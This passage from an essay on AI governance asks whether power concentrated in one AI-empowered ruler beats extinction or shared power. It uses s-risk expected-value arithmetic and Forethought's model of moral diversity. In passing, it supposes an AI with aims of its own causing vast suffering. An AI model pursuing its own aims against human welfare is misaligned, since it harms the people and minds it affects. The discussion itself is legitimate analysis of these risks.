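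The critic added that a minuscule concern for suffering would be enough to design it away only if removing it required giving up almost nothing and the ruler had no reason to keep it. Habryka later agreed that some people probably have no concern for *some* others, and doubted only that anyone has no concern for *any* others. This concedes most of the critic's point, since a ruler could love their family and be kind to humanity but feel nothing for fish or software.

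Software could be the larger problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses machines that have conscious experiences and desires, and so might matter morally. Nobody knows whether a ruler's AI workers would be like this. If they were, and they suffered, the ruler could be generous to humans with little sacrifice only because the workers bore the burden. If each person's comfortable life took the labour of a thousand such workers, there would be about 8 trillion of them, but the ruler would see only happy humans. It might be easy to build workers who enjoyed their work, but a ruler with only mild goodwill might not think to do it.

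Judged by the three standards of benevolence, the cases come out roughly as follows.

| The ruler's world | Better than extinction? | Does everyone alive now live well? | Close to the best possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is rich and free, at the ruler's pleasure | Yes | Yes, unless living well requires a say | Probably not |
| Worship is compulsory and refusers go to prison | Yes, to most people | No | No |
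| Everyone has the same religion and edited memories | Probably | Only if happiness is enough | Probably not |
| Happier creatures replace existing people | Yes, if their happiness counts | No | Possibly |
| Humans are rich, but vast numbers of other minds suffer | Depends on the numbers | Yes for humans, no for the rest | No |

### When a small chance decides the verdict

Someone might accept that most rulers would produce one of the better worlds in this table and still think that giving one person control is a terrible gamble. In *lwlw's shortform*, lwlw fears that researchers will succeed in controlling AI, that power will then become concentrated, and that whoever holds it will abuse it. We would avoid extinction but face an s-risk, or astronomical suffering. One commenter replied that people rarely want terrible things for their own sake, but even a rare outcome can make the gamble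 a bad one if it is terrible enough.

Let extinction count as 0 and a good future as +1. Suppose the ruler produces a good future with 95% probability and a terrible one, worth −*k*, with 5% probability. The expected value of this gamble is 0.95 − 0.05*k*, so it is better than extinction only if the terrible future is less than 19 times as bad as the good one is good.

The break-even point is 9 if the chance of a terrible future is 10%, and 99 if it is 1%. Herd's estimates cover this range, so someone could accept all of them and still prefer extinction.

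The value of *k* depends on how many victims there are and how much each one's suffering counts. Suppose the good future contains a trillion happy people. If a sadistic ruler would torment a thousand enemies and create nobody else, each victim would have to outweigh 19 billion happy people for *k* to reach 19. If the ruler would create a trillion victims, each would have to outweigh only 19. Habryka's argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that few people would want vast numbers of victims.

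Some critics think even a few victims are too many. Habryka considers this position confused and asks us to imagine a life that is wonderful except for a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most of us would gladly accept such a life, and Habryka thinks the proportion of torture in the futures under discussion would probably be even smaller.

The critic replied that this comparison makes three assumptions. The first is that endless torture is just many brief moments of torture added together, when much of the horror may come from its going on and on. The second is that we can add up the good and bad moments of a life separately, and the third is that we can do the same across different people. The person in Habryka's example gets 10,000 good years in return for the pain, but a tortured enemy gets nothing in return, even if other people are happy. The critic admitted that rejecting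 these assumptions also leads to strange conclusions. More facts about Putin wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still choose differently.

lwlw goes further and treats an s-risk as infinitely bad. In that case no probability is small enough to ignore. But this doesn't automatically count against a human ruler, because an AI with aims of its own might also cause suffering on a huge scale, and one of lwlw's readers thought this just as likely. If every option carries some chance of an infinitely bad outcome, the best we can do is pick the one with the smallest chance. At the other extreme, another reader said that some people consider any existence better than none. For them the ruler can't do worse than extinction, whatever happens.

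A world of shared power may be a better comparison than extinction. If we could have one worth 0.5 on the same scale, a ruler with a 5% chance of producing a terrible future would be better only if *k* were below 9.

One of the critics who would rather have no future than a paradise with one tortured person would still accept the risk if everyone alive agreed to it without knowing who the victims would be, and could opt out of the most dangerous parts. A sole ruler could impose the risk without asking anyone.

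### What one person's values leave out

Even a ruler who never hurts anyone can overlook something important. This is a large part of why Forethought, in *The value of moral diversity*, prefers between 10,000 and a million powerholders to one.

Suppose one person in 10,000 has some rare and valuable concern, perhaps for a kind of digital mind that everyone else ignores. A randomly chosen person lacks it with probability 0.9999, so the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people has it is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>.

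| People sharing power | Chance that at least one has the concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

A person with the best values also needs the power to act on them. In Forethought's model, people with the best values are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who wants a good life for humans in our own galaxy and cares little what happens elsewhere. If powerholders bid for space at an auction, easygoers push up prices near home, and bodhisattvas and rivals share the distant galaxies. In the model, the value of the future is the share of resources that goes to bodhisattvas.

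If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000, a single ruler would achieve on average 0.01% of the possible value. A group of a thousand would achieve about 9%, and a group of ten thousand about 43%. Larger groups approach 50%, because there are as many rivals as bodhisattvas.

A ruler with only mild goodwill is an easygoer. They might make the Milky Way a lovely place to live and never think about the billions of other galaxies. Everyone alive would live well, but on this model the future would be worth almost nothing compared with what it could have been. Easygoers do little harm when many people share power, because somebody else will buy the resources they don't want. A sole ruler would have to decide to give those resources away. Habryka hopes that a ruler who didn't care about the cosmos would hand it to someone who did. The ruler would lose very little they cared about, but might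 worry that anyone given a galaxy could become a threat.

The result depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, which Forethought can only guess. It estimates that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million to one in four, and at the high end a single ruler wouldn't be such a bad bet.

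Sharing power can also lead people with weak goodwill to do more good. Suppose a thousand versions of the ruler who never tires of monuments share power, each with different taste in monuments. Each values a dollar spent on everyone's welfare at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own monuments, so none of them would pay for welfare alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each gives up a dollar's worth of monuments for $1,000 of welfare spending, which they value at one dollar, so they break even. With 2,000 of them, each gains twice what they give up. In general, a deal like this needs at least 1/*m* people, where *m* is how much each values a dollar spent on the shared good relative to a dollar spent on themselves. Forethought's guess is that *m* lies between 1 and one in a million, so the chance of a deal keeps improving up to about a million people.

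Giving power to more people also raises the chance of including a "destroyer", who would wreck everything if they could. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, and doubts that one could wreck everything alone. If one could, the best number of powerholders in the model would be about 10,000, the lower end of Forethought's range.

The model assumes that using twice as many resources well is twice as good, and that powerholders are as varied as randomly chosen people. A thousand employees of one AI company would be much more alike. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the model's range.

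A single ruler could make up for some of this by telling the AI to build the strongest case for every value system anyone has ever held, and then to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would give such an order. A ruler with only mild goodwill who sees that everyone is happy has little reason to give it.
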